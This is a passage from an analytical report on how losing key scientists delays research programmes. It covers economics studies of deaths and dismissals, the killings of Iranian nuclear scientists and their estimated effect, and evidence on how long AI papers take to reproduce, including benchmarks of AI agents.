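Economists call such deaths and dismissals natural experiments because they affect some research groups and not others for reasons unrelated to how the work was going. The later output of the unaffected groups shows roughly what the affected groups would have produced without the loss. Any estimate of delay compares this with what the affected groups actually produced.

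Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, show why measuring the effect of a death requires a comparison group. They followed American inventors who had shared a patent with someone who later died at 60 or younger. After the death, the survivors' earnings levelled off and their newer patents had fewer citations. The same thing happened to similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, because earnings tend to level off with age and recent patents have had less time to collect citations. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would have attributed all of these changes to the death.

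To build the comparison group, Jaravel and colleagues paired each of 4,714 dead inventors with a living one who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They then followed the living inventor's collaborators from the date the other inventor died. If the dead inventor's collaborators went from ten patents to eight, while the comparison group went from ten to nine, the death would account for one of the two lost patents.

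The method fails if the two groups were already diverging, so economists also check the years before the death. In this case the groups had followed roughly parallel trends. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) also started with 248 eminent life scientists who had died while still active and excluded the 136 whose deaths their colleagues could have anticipated, since those colleagues might have started to adjust beforehand.

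### German and Austrian science departments

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) reports that by the end of 1934 the government had dismissed 13.6 per cent of physicists, 13.1 per cent of chemists and 18.3 per cent of mathematicians at German universities. Those dismissed were often the best in their fields, and included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost no one because the law covered none of their staff, so they could serve as the comparison group.

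A later study, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its facilities cut it by 0.05. The standard deviation measures how widely departments differ from one another. Neither loss would move a department far in the ranking. If output follows a bell curve, a department in the exact middle would have 58 per cent of departments ahead of it after losing the scientists, and 52 per cent after losing the facilities.

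The bigger difference was in how long the losses lasted. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reports that bombing reduced output by about 5 per cent in 1950, but that most of the effect had gone by 1961. By 1970 the bombed departments were doing slightly better than the others, perhaps because rebuilding had given them newer equipment. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. An earlier draft, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), put the total loss of output at 33.5 per cent from the dismissals and 5.7 per cent from the bombing.

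The first figure is well above the share of scientists dismissed, partly because the dismissed scientists were better than average. The rest of the gap arose because eminent scientists attract other good ones, so a department that lost its stars then hired weaker people, who in turn attracted weaker people. This is also why losing a star did so much more damage than losing an ordinary member of staff.

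The same mechanism means that the figures probably overstate the combined loss to Germany and Austria. A good physicist who turned down a department that had lost its leading scientists may have gone to one that hadn't, which would widen the gap between the two departments without reducing the number of papers the country produced.

Another reason facilities recovered quickly is that most of them were ordinary buildings and equipment that money could replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler's research on laboratory accidents, which Ganguli and Waldinger cite, found that scientists had more trouble recovering when they lost things they had developed for their own work, such as new instruments or genetically engineered animals. The Weizmann Institute's tumour samples belong in that category.

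### The colleagues who stayed

Although departments that lost brilliant scientists did worse for almost fifty years, Waldinger found no sign, up to 1938, that scientists who remained in departments with many dismissals were less productive afterwards than scientists in departments with none. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a department has ten chemists, of whom nine publish one paper a year and the tenth publishes three. If the government dismisses the tenth, the department's output falls from twelve papers to nine, although the remaining chemists work as well as before. A replacement who publishes one paper a year brings the total to ten. The department then stays a sixth below its old level until it can attract someone as good as the chemist it lost.

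Losing a coauthor of average quality to dismissal cut a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, and losing a better one cut it further. The effect was confined to pairs who had published together within the previous four years. Many of these pairs worked in different cities, so much of the loss fell on universities other than the one that had dismissed the scientist. When estimating a delay, it is therefore more useful to know who collaborated with the missing person than who worked in the same building.

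### What collaborators lose when a star dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found a similar result in a different science and period. They studied 112 star scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57, and 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools. After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent, with papers in more cited journals given more weight. Part of the fall was in papers they would have written with the star, but their other work declined too.

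The fall became statistically significant only three or four years after the death, and there was no recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the collaborators took some time to use up the star's last ideas. American research grants also typically ran for three to five years, so some collaborators may not have felt the loss until they had to apply for their next grant.

Collaborators who worked on the same topics as the star lost more than the rest, which suggests that they were missing a source of ideas. Help with getting money was probably not the main loss, since collaborators of stars with good connections to funding panels did not lose more than others. On average, collaborators had last published with the star about nine years before the death, so few can have been in the middle of a joint project. This fits badly with Waldinger's finding that only recent collaborations mattered.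 The reason may be that biomedical stars had more influence on former collaborators than an average German physicist had.

Inventors in companies also lose a good deal when a co-inventor dies. In Jaravel, Petkova and Bell's study, the survivors' losses grew gradually. Eight years after the death, they earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year, and produced 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations.

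Jaravel and colleagues then looked at people who had worked for the same company as the dead inventor but had never shared a patent with the inventor, and found no such loss among them. The loss was concentrated among close partners, and mostly in the kind of work they used to do together. Of the explanations they tested, the best fit was that two people get better at working together over several projects. This is good statistical evidence that hiring equally good people does not restore a team.

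Bankruptcies provide another test because they break up teams whose members are still alive. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But when former collaborators moved to a new company together, their productivity rose. Some of that rise may have come from leaving a company that was holding them back, rather than from staying together. Still, the findings suggest that losing its organisation harms a team's work less than being split up does.

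### When the employer fills the gap

None of these results describes what a company does when it badly needs the work to continue. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. The study identified 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly at 60 or younger and had worked full-time until shortly before their deaths. It followed everyone who had shared a patent with one of them in the ten years before the death.

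As in America, the surviving collaborators produced fewer patents on average. But Poege and colleagues found no loss among those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor. These coworkers were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. The promotions came almost at once, before any change in productivity, so they weren't a reward for better work.

Poege and colleagues attribute this to bargaining power. An employer that has just lost an inventor needs someone who already understands the project, and finding and training an outsider takes time. The remaining collaborators can therefore ask for more money, staff or freedom, which help them make up for the loss. Former collaborators at other companies lose the same partner but don't gain this bargaining power.

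The company still loses the dead inventor's own output, and any extra resources it gives the survivors may have to come from another project, which would then run late. But for a project that managers prioritize, this evidence is the most encouraging available, because it suggests that they can protect the remaining team members from most of the damage.

### Why a field can recover when a team does not

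*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015), a second study of star scientists, seems at first to contradict the earlier one. It examines what happened to the fields of 452 stars after they died, including the work of people who had never collaborated with them. It divides the research into 3,076 very narrow subfields, each made up of the articles that a database rated most similar to one of the star's late papers, based on keywords and wording.

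The comparison subfields came from stars who were still alive. For example, for a 1998 *Science* article on yeast from the laboratory of a biologist who died in 2003, the economists could choose among ten other articles published in *Science* that year. Each had a similar number of authors and was led by a living star about the same age as the biologist.

After a star scientist died, articles by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had been writing only about 11 per cent of the subfield's articles, so their decline reduced its output by roughly 2 per cent, while the rise among non-collaborators added nearly 8 per cent. The subfield's estimated overall gain was about 5 per cent, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Within five years, non-collaborators had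 fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Stars had rarely kept outsiders out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a government funding panel and only three edited a journal. It seems more likely that outsiders had not wanted to challenge a famous expert in the expert's own subfield. Fewer outsiders came in when the star's close collaborators controlled funding or journals, or when the people in the subfield mostly worked with one another.

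Azoulay and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the world was better off without the stars. They left the star's own articles out of all the counts, so the 5 per cent gain does not account for what the star would have written. The newcomers also did different work, tackling the subfield's main topics but drawing on other literature and mostly not building on the star's papers. A field can therefore recover its volume of research without recovering the results that the dead scientist was close to finding, and those might take much longer than five years to appear.

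A scientist's death can permanently hold back their collaborators, who can't easily replace the years of shared experience, while the field soon publishes as much as before. The field has thousands of other scientists, some of whom had been waiting for an opening. The local delay is therefore long, but the world delay is probably short, as long as outsiders can read the earlier work, get funding for their own and see a reason to enter the field.

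### Where the dismissed scientists went

Another reason the German dismissals caused a shorter delay worldwide is that most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and took their knowledge with them. In the same month as the dismissal law, the director of the London School of Economics set up a council to help them find posts abroad. An American committee followed that year, and in 1935 some of the dismissed scholars founded their own organisation. The 33.5 per cent that German and Austrian departments lost was therefore partly a transfer to universities elsewhere. Ganguli and Waldinger cite several studies in which highly skilled immigrants had large effects on science and invention in their new countries.

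Emigration protects the world's stock of knowledge much better than it protects the team left behind. German physicists and chemists who lost a coauthor to dismissal became 13 and 16.5 per cent less productive, respectively, even though the coauthor was often alive and could write letters. These losses were at least as large as those of American scientists whose coauthor had died. The comparison is rough, because the studies cover different sciences and periods, but it gives no sign that scientists were much better off with a former coauthor abroad than with one who had died.

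Emigration also tends to be permanent. Few emigrant scientists returned after earlier wars and persecutions, and those who settle abroad often help former colleagues to follow them. Doctoral students in German mathematics departments that had lost their best people had worse careers, so a dismissal in 1933 could still reduce the number of experienced mathematicians twenty years later.

### Ukraine since 2022

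The number of papers with a Ukrainian author fell by about 10 per cent between 2021 and 2022, after Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. At the country's top 100 universities, it fell from 8,709 to 7,857. The economists Ganguli and Waldinger think this understates the eventual damage, because many papers published in 2022 reported work finished before the war. But the measured fall may also be too large, because the database was still adding papers from 2022 when they counted.

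Ganguli and Waldinger searched news reports and found that 22 of the 100 universities had suffered substantial physical damage. Output at those universities fell no faster than at the rest. They conclude that the decline so far came mainly from the loss of people and of contact with foreign colleagues, as the German evidence would suggest.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on ruling out other explanations. By January 2023 the war had reportedly damaged 40 per cent of the energy system, and power cuts stop experiments in undamaged laboratories too. Comparing damaged universities with undamaged ones would not reveal the effect of those cuts.

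Nobody knows how many scientists had left Ukraine. Of 535 leading researchers, 5.4 per cent had published with a foreign address by 2023. The ministry responsible for science estimated that 10 per cent of all researchers had gone abroad, and a survey early in 2023 put the figure at 18.9 per cent. The figures differ partly because publication records miss the many emigrants who kept their Ukrainian posts and went on publishing under the old address, while people who answer surveys may not be typical. Martial law barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving, and some scientists joined the army.

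Scientists can also leave research without leaving their country. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, many left science because their salaries were low and they had no materials to work with. The financier George Soros funded small grants for nearly 30,000 scientists, which persuaded some of them to stay in science. Ganguli and Waldinger recommend similar help for scientists who remain in Ukraine, since a physicist who spends five years in another job may never return to research.

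### From publications to one urgent project

These studies counted papers, patents and citations per year. They did not measure how many months a project was delayed, which is what managers of an urgent engineering project want to know. A scientist whose output falls by 8 per cent might finish every project 8 per cent more slowly, or might finish the important one on time and drop a minor one.

Suppose the work does slow down evenly. A team of ten people who contribute equally has a year of work left when one of them dies. If the other nine carry on as before, the team works at 90 per cent of its old speed and finishes about 40 days late. If each of the nine also becomes 8 per cent less productive, the delay grows to two and a half months. But in the American medical schools, a productivity loss of that size took years to develop, so a project with only a year left would probably end before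 most of it appeared. Poege and colleagues' results also suggest that an employer could prevent much of that loss.

The calculation could be far too low for another reason. It assumes that the other members can share out the dead member's tenth of the work. This is reasonable for papers, because one scientist's paper on yeast does not have to wait for another's on hepatitis. But an engineering project, like the bomb programmes, can go no faster than its slowest part. If the person who died was the only one who could make a component work, the project may be delayed for as long as it takes someone else to learn how. A three-month stoppage would barely change annual counts of papers, even if it caused the project to miss its deadline.

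The finding about outsiders generalizes least well. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin caution against applying their results to "big science", such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that one or a few huge teams make up the whole field. A secret project is even less open. Outsiders cannot read its papers or apply for money to continue its work, and may not know it exists. Only a rival already working on the same problem would step in after a death.

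Most of the studies also concern the loss of one person at a time, which leaves the rest of the team to explain the work to a successor. The German dismissals removed more people at once, but the universities could not fill most of the vacant posts quickly, and a government in a hurry would try harder to fill them. Even in Germany, a subject usually lost between an eighth and a fifth of its scientists. The estimate for a 10 per cent loss can't simply be multiplied by five to cover the loss of half a team, because at some point nobody is left who knows how the parts of the work fit together. The killings of weapons scientists are closer to losses from an urgent project, but there have been few such killings and the programmes were secret.

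## Attacks on weapons scientists and their effect on programmes

Since the Second World War, several governments have attacked scientists to delay an enemy's weapons programme, but nobody knows with much precision how long the attacks delayed those programmes. *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, by the political scientists Jordan and Whitlark, draws on nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists for this purpose. They conclude that such attacks may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and could make the country want the weapon more. An older analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center called the possible advantages "modest at best".

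Collecting more cases would not settle how much attacks delay weapons programmes, because governments don't choose their targets at random. They attack the programmes they fear most, which tend to be the ones closest to success. A programme that lost two years to an attack could therefore still finish sooner than one that was never attacked.

### Two rocket programmes

In August 1943 British bombers raided Peenemünde, the research centre on Germany's Baltic coast where engineers were developing the V-2 rocket. Several hundred people died, most of them foreign labourers. Walter Dornberger, who ran the programme, estimated that the raid delayed it by four to six weeks, while British official historians put the delay at about two months. But test rockets kept breaking up in flight well into 1944, and if that fault determined when the V-2 was ready, the raid may have delayed the first attacks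 on London very little. The raid also killed Walter Thiel, who had led the work on the engine, but his engine had already flown successfully in October 1942, so the programme probably needed him less than it would have two years earlier.

In the early 1960s Egypt hired German engineers, some of whom had worked on Germany's wartime rockets, to build rockets that could reach Israel. Israel's intelligence service tried to drive them away with threats and violence. By the middle of the decade most had left, and Egypt never got a dependable rocket. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to these outcomes. West Germany, under pressure from Israel, had also helped the engineers find jobs at home. Egypt was short of money, and the rockets lacked a working guidance system. Some Israeli officials at the time thought the intelligence service had exaggerated the danger. Egypt never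 finished the project, so there is no completion date from which to calculate a delay.

The German scientists in Egypt could go elsewhere, so their case is a poor guide to what scientists working for their own country will do.

### Who died in Iran

Most of the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists before 2025 took place between 2010 and 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regard as the architect of Iran's nuclear programme, was killed in November 2020 in an attack that Iran blamed on Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six deaths before 2025, while Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007. The counts may differ partly because the sources define "nuclear scientist" differently. For example, one victim in January 2012 was a chemical engineering graduate whom Iran described as a supervisor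 at its Natanz enrichment plant, according to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*.

In June 2025, during a 12-day war in which Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, Israel killed at least 14 scientists and openly acknowledged doing so. Some totals are close to 20. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found 19 names, 11 from a list the Israeli military published and eight from Iranian media. It could not connect any of the eight with Iran's weapons organisations. One of the eight was an artificial intelligence specialist who may have died only because a nearby building exploded, and another was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. The higher totals are therefore a better measure of how many people died than of how much expertise Iran lost.

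A second war began on 28 February 2026. Frontline's television documentary *Strike on Iran* (2026) recounts that the war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Ali Larijani, who had been in charge of nuclear policy decisions. Their deaths hardly affected Iran's technical knowledge, but they may have changed whether and when Iran tries to build a weapon.

### Rival accounts of the loss

The Institute for Science and International Security makes the most detailed case that the deaths in 2025 did grave damage. Nine of the eleven people on the Israeli list had worked on the weapons effort that, according to American intelligence, Iran halted in 2003, and several had gone on to senior management. Their average age was 60. The Institute thinks that only a few people in such a secretive programme are likely to have known how all the parts were meant to fit together. Al Majalla's *Can Israel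 kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive, after taking some 110,000 documents from Tehran in 2018. Successors would then have less information as well as less experience. But nobody outside Iran knows how many other copies exist. When the leaders of the weapons effort scaled it down in 2003, they agreed to document everything they had done and to keep their staff.

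Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, regards the nuclear material as much more important than the scientists. "Once you have the material, then the rest is reasonably well-known," he said in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), an Associated Press story. In the same story, Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expected Iran to find substitutes from "maybe the next league down" who would get the job done eventually. The president of the Tehran university that lost five of the scientists said their deaths had left a gap that would take time to close, but that the university could still fill their places.

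Israeli and Iranian officials, who have a stake in the answer, give more extreme estimates. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said in June 2025 that losing the whole group had set Iran back "by quite a number of years". Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy agency, told Frontline that the killings had had "zero impact", because the dead were university lecturers who did not work for his organisation. Even if Eslami is right about his own agency, that does not show how the killings affected weapons work, because the eleven people on the Israeli list were all connected with a separate defence research body.

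Zarka also argued that earlier setbacks must have worked, because without them Iran "would have had a bomb a long time ago". This is true only if Iran was trying to build one the whole time. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that it was not, although Israel and some outside experts say Iran secretly preserved key parts of its old weapons effort. If Iran had stopped, the lack of a bomb in 2025 is poor evidence that killing scientists delayed one.

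Whether Podvig or the Institute is right depends partly on where Iran's uranium is. Inspectors have been unable to verify the location of some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They believe about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. If Iran needed a year to dig it out and prepare it, new scientists could learn the work in that time, and the deaths might cause no delay. But Iran may have hidden some uranium and centrifuges elsewhere. In that worst case, it could have weapons-grade material within weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Designing and assembling the weapon would then take longer than preparing the uranium, so any time lost to inexperience would delay the bomb.

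This may also be why Podvig's view seems to conflict with Waldinger's finding that German science departments took far longer to recover from losing people than from losing buildings. A university can buy new equipment, but a country that has lost its enriched uranium may need years to make more.

### How far away a weapon is

Estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme have ranged from months to many years, partly because some measure the time needed to rebuild three large enrichment plants and others the time needed to make one bomb from uranium that Iran already has. Rebuilding the plants would take much longer. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of the confusion to people using an estimate of one to answer a question about the other.

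| Date | Source of the estimate | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | Time to build a weapon, once Iran decided to | 3 to 6 months |
| June 2025 | First report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | Setback to the programme | Months |
| June 2025 | Zarka | Setback from the killings | "Quite a number of years" |
| Mid-2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons | "Many years" |
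| July 2025 | The Pentagon, citing a later intelligence report | Setback to the programme | 1 to 2 years |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | Time to build a weapon, once Iran decided to | 9 months to a year |
| November 2026 | Ephraim Asculai | Further delay from the military damage | Perhaps no more than 2 or 3 years |

The figures for May 2026 come from a Reuters story published by Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). American agencies had already reached the same estimate after the strikes of June 2025, and two months of renewed war did not change it. The events of June 2025 added roughly half a year to the earlier estimate of three to six months. That delay also reflects the bombed plants and the buried uranium, so the scientists' deaths would account for only part of it.

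The intelligence estimates may leave out some of the effect of the deaths, however. Reuters listed the killings among the reasons Iran might be further back than the estimates suggest. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, said the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Lower reliability causes a delay only if something fails. Suppose a first device would have worked nine times out of ten with the dead scientists' help but only six times out of ten without it, and that correcting a failure takes a year. The deaths would then cause a year's delay three times out of ten and no delay otherwise, an average of 3.6 months.

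The American figure also applies only if Iran has decided to build a weapon. A country that never makes that decision can remain nine months to a year away indefinitely. The estimate therefore does not show when Iran would have a weapon, and if Iran had not started building one, it is unsurprising that the estimate stayed the same for almost a year.

Later assessments are no more precise. Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026) reported that Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, told a conference in July 2026 that Iran still had the expertise, the uranium and some centrifuges. Sima Shine, a former head of the Mossad's research division, warned at the same conference that Iran could reach nuclear weapons capability within weeks if it kept its uranium and continued to run advanced centrifuges. Press TV's *Iran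 says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026) reported that Iran's delegation to the IAEA declared in September that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and could be expected to report this whatever the actual damage.

The most recent estimate, made 17 months after the killings, is from Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than four decades. He told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge", along with most of the equipment. He was not certain that the military damage would delay Iran by more than another two or three years. He also stressed that the lack of inspections made the state of the Isfahan site hard to assess.

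### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the deaths

The studies of sudden deaths had comparison groups, but no comparable programme suffered the same bombing as Iran's and kept its scientists. The June 2025 strikes removed people, buildings, equipment and a copy of the records within days, so the effect of losing the people is hard to isolate. A specialist who survived may have had no workshop to return to. The losses may also have compounded one another, because an experienced engineer is most useful when a team has to rebuild a damaged plant. Losing both could delay a programme more than the two separate losses added together.

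The earlier killings are slightly better evidence because they happened without a bombing campaign. The Institute for Science and International Security describes them as disruptive at first but manageable in the long run. But they overlapped with other sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and which Al Majalla attributes to the United States and Israel. Lova Rinel, an analyst in Paris, judged that Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020 "delayed the program but they still have a program". Even if isolated killings have small effects, killing many senior people at once could have a large one.

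Satellite pictures also can't show whether a shortage of experts is slowing Iran's nuclear programme. By March 2026, journalists working with Frontline had found no sign of large-scale rebuilding at Iran's three main nuclear sites. A shortage of experts could explain that, but so could fear of another strike, a lack of money or a decision by Iran's leaders to wait. Iran could also choose to rebuild slowly in secret rather than quickly, and the Arms Control Association points out that outsiders do not know which it would choose. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the 2025 strikes.

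Some months before his death, Larijani told Frontline that Iran was like an inventor whose machine had been stolen but who still knew how to make another. The comparison fits the bombing of a centrifuge hall, but it fits less well when the scientists have died too, unless they had taught others what they knew.

### What works against a delay

Many of the dead scientists had been teaching, and ten of the eleven on the Israeli list held university posts. One of them, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had said two months before his death that nuclear knowledge in Iran was spread across universities and research centres nationwide. An expert told Frontline that the victims were older and that Iran had worked hard over the past decade or more to train others in theoretical physics and nuclear work. Most of the relevant scientists probably survived, since an Israeli commander who helped plan the killings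 said Israel had identified roughly 100 of them before choosing its targets.

But a lecture course can't pass on everything. Someone who was 35 in 2025 was 13 when the old weapons effort stopped, too young to have worked on it. This resembles the loss of skills MacKenzie and Spinardi described, although Iran's pause had lasted about two decades rather than two generations, and many people who remember the old effort may still be alive.

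Al Majalla reports that Iran also moved surviving scientists and their families into guarded villas and found replacements for those who taught. This makes further deaths less likely, but a scientist in hiding has fewer chances to train students or help colleagues. Secrecy and relocation had already hurt several biological weapons programmes.

Expertise can also come from abroad. Iranian scientists made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutes in 2024, according to Al Majalla, which predicted that the killings would encourage more such contacts. Knowledge can also leave a damaged programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States worried that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills, so it paid for civilian research to keep them employed. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) offers this as a model for dealing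 with expertise that survives an attack. West Germany did something similar for the rocket engineers in Egypt, but the approach depends on a government willing to cooperate.

An attack can also make a country more determined, which could outweigh all of these effects. After Fakhrizadeh's death, as Agahi recounts, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, use more advanced centrifuges and reduce some inspections unless it got sanctions relief. Iran had been expanding its programme since 2019 in response to renewed American sanctions, so the killing was not the only reason. Still, at least one killing was followed by faster work on the material, which Podvig considers the most important part.

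Shine said that by July 2026 the dominant voices in Iran were calling nuclear weapons a necessity. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) similarly suggested in September that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing. This change of mood followed two wars, so nobody can say how much of it came from the scientists' deaths. If an attack adds a year to the work but persuades a government to start five years earlier than it would have, the weapon arrives four years sooner. Proposals to sabotage AI projects face the same problem.

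### Frightening recruits

Supporters of the killings also expect them to discourage people from taking the dead scientists' places. During the 2025 war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of Iranian scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks this could make recovery far slower than after the earlier attacks. CSIS adds that Israel had penetrated Iran's security services so deeply that Iran would struggle to trust new recruits to a secret programme.

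The argument is plausible, but there is hardly any direct evidence for or against it. Scientists who refuse secret work don't announce it, though an Iranian official claimed that hundreds were ready to replace the dead. Refusing may also be dangerous. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, point out that Iran's own government has intimidated its nuclear scientists over four decades and imprisoned some, so a physicist threatened by both sides might well go on working.

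Fear may also drive people out of research unrelated to weapons. An opinion article in Physics World warns that younger researchers may abandon sensitive fields. That would leave a future weapons programme with fewer people to recruit, but medicine, energy and basic physics would lose researchers first.

### Whether scientists are lawful targets

The laws of war forbid deliberately killing civilians. Scientists might lose that protection if they belonged to the armed forces or took a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about whether the Iranian scientists did either.

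Zarka said that Israel had killed the scientists for their personal part in making a nuclear weapon rather than for knowing physics. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers them legitimate targets because they were helping to arm a government that has called for Israel's elimination. The Arms Control Association, which favours negotiated limits on weapons, calls the killings illegal and stresses that neither Israel nor the United States produced evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. If Iran had not decided to, it is harder to argue that its scientists were taking part in hostilities, though their links to a defence research body support that argument. Laurie Blank, a specialist in the laws of war at Emory University, thought in June 2025 that outsiders knew too little about the scientists' roles to reach a firm conclusion.

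The killings between 2010 and 2020 are harder to defend because they took place outside open war. *Assassination*, a peer-reviewed article written after the first of them, states that scientists are legally civilians and that laws against murder protect them like anyone else. It adds that some modern theories of just war would treat civilians who contribute to an unjust threat partly as combatants, a moral claim that does not change the law.

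Lawyers also have to consider bystanders. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived in the same building as one of the scientists killed in June 2025, told Frontline that his daughter, son-in-law and grandson had died in the attack.

Podvig asked where a government that kills scientists would stop, and whether it would kill physics students next. The careers of the people attacked in 2010 show how hard it would be to set a limit. According to Physics World, three of them had been involved in SESAME, an international project in the Middle East to build a source of intense light for research. SESAME's president insisted that such a machine was in no sense a nuclear facility.

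## How long AI results take to reproduce

There is much better evidence on how long AI results take to reproduce than on the timing of secret weapons programmes, because AI researchers publish many of their results and other people often try to repeat them. Some of this evidence concerns single papers, which one person can occasionally reproduce in a few weeks. The rest concerns whole models, which need the computing power of a large company.

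### One researcher and 255 papers

Edward Raff, a computer scientist at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers dating from 1984 to 2017. For each paper, he wrote his own program from the published description without looking at the authors' code. He counted an attempt as a success if the program confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims, allowing for small differences in the numbers. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent (Raff, 2019, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*).

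As he remembered it, he usually couldn't reproduce a result because the paper left out a step, described one ambiguously, or didn't give the value of a setting that turned out to matter a great deal. He rarely suspected that the result was false. Collins found similar gaps in the laser papers.

Raff emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. This may be the study's most relevant result for anyone who has inherited documents from a team that can no longer answer questions. The answers may not account for the whole difference, because authors who reply may also write clearer papers, and Raff thinks a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. He reproduced 139 of the 205 papers (68 per cent) whose authors he never contacted, presumably because he wrote mostly when he was stuck.

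In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) worked out start and finish dates for 90 of the papers he had reproduced. The median time was 53.5 days, but the average was 218.8 days because some papers took years. The longest effort in the original study lasted four and a half years. These figures count calendar days, including days when Raff was not working on the papers, so a full-time team would have been faster. But they leave out the 93 papers he never reproduced. His statistical analysis treats those as not reproduced yet, much as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

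In that analysis, the most readable papers took less than a quarter of the usual time to reproduce, and the least readable took nearly four times as long. But Raff graded readability by how many times he had to read a paper before his program was complete, so the grade partly measures how hard the paper was to reproduce.

Raff's results are one person's and may not apply to people with different skills. He had access to a cluster, a large group of linked computers, but never reproduced a paper that needed one. He couldn't tell whether those papers left out details of the cluster setup or whether the software was harder to write. His failure to reproduce them matters for frontier AI because frontier models need far larger clusters than any paper in his sample did.

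### AI agents try the same job

AI agents, language models that can write and run code by themselves, now attempt to reproduce AI papers in hours. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and up to 12 hours for each. The agents could not use the original code, but they had written clarifications from the papers' authors. An agent's score was the share of 8,316 small requirements that it met, weighted by importance. The best agent at the time, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent.

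Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning attempted four of the same papers, with clarifications from the authors. On three of these papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The human score is better than it sounds, since the authors' own code would not have met all the requirements either.

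*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes a more elaborate agent that scored 30.5 and 33.7 per cent on PaperBench with two different models, about ten points more than simpler agents built on the same models. Training a model specifically for replication also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) describes a fairly small model that learned by practising on replication tasks and then beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ones it had not practised.

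A newer test comes closer to measuring the effect of losing records. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 papers from a 2025 conference by what their authors had released. The best agent reproduced the main result of 41 per cent of papers released with code, data and weights. The figure was 27 per cent when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 per cent when there was no code. Each group contained different papers, so the missing material may not explain all of the drop. The agents ran mostly on models with downloadable weights rather than on the strongest models available, so agents using the strongest models would probably do better.

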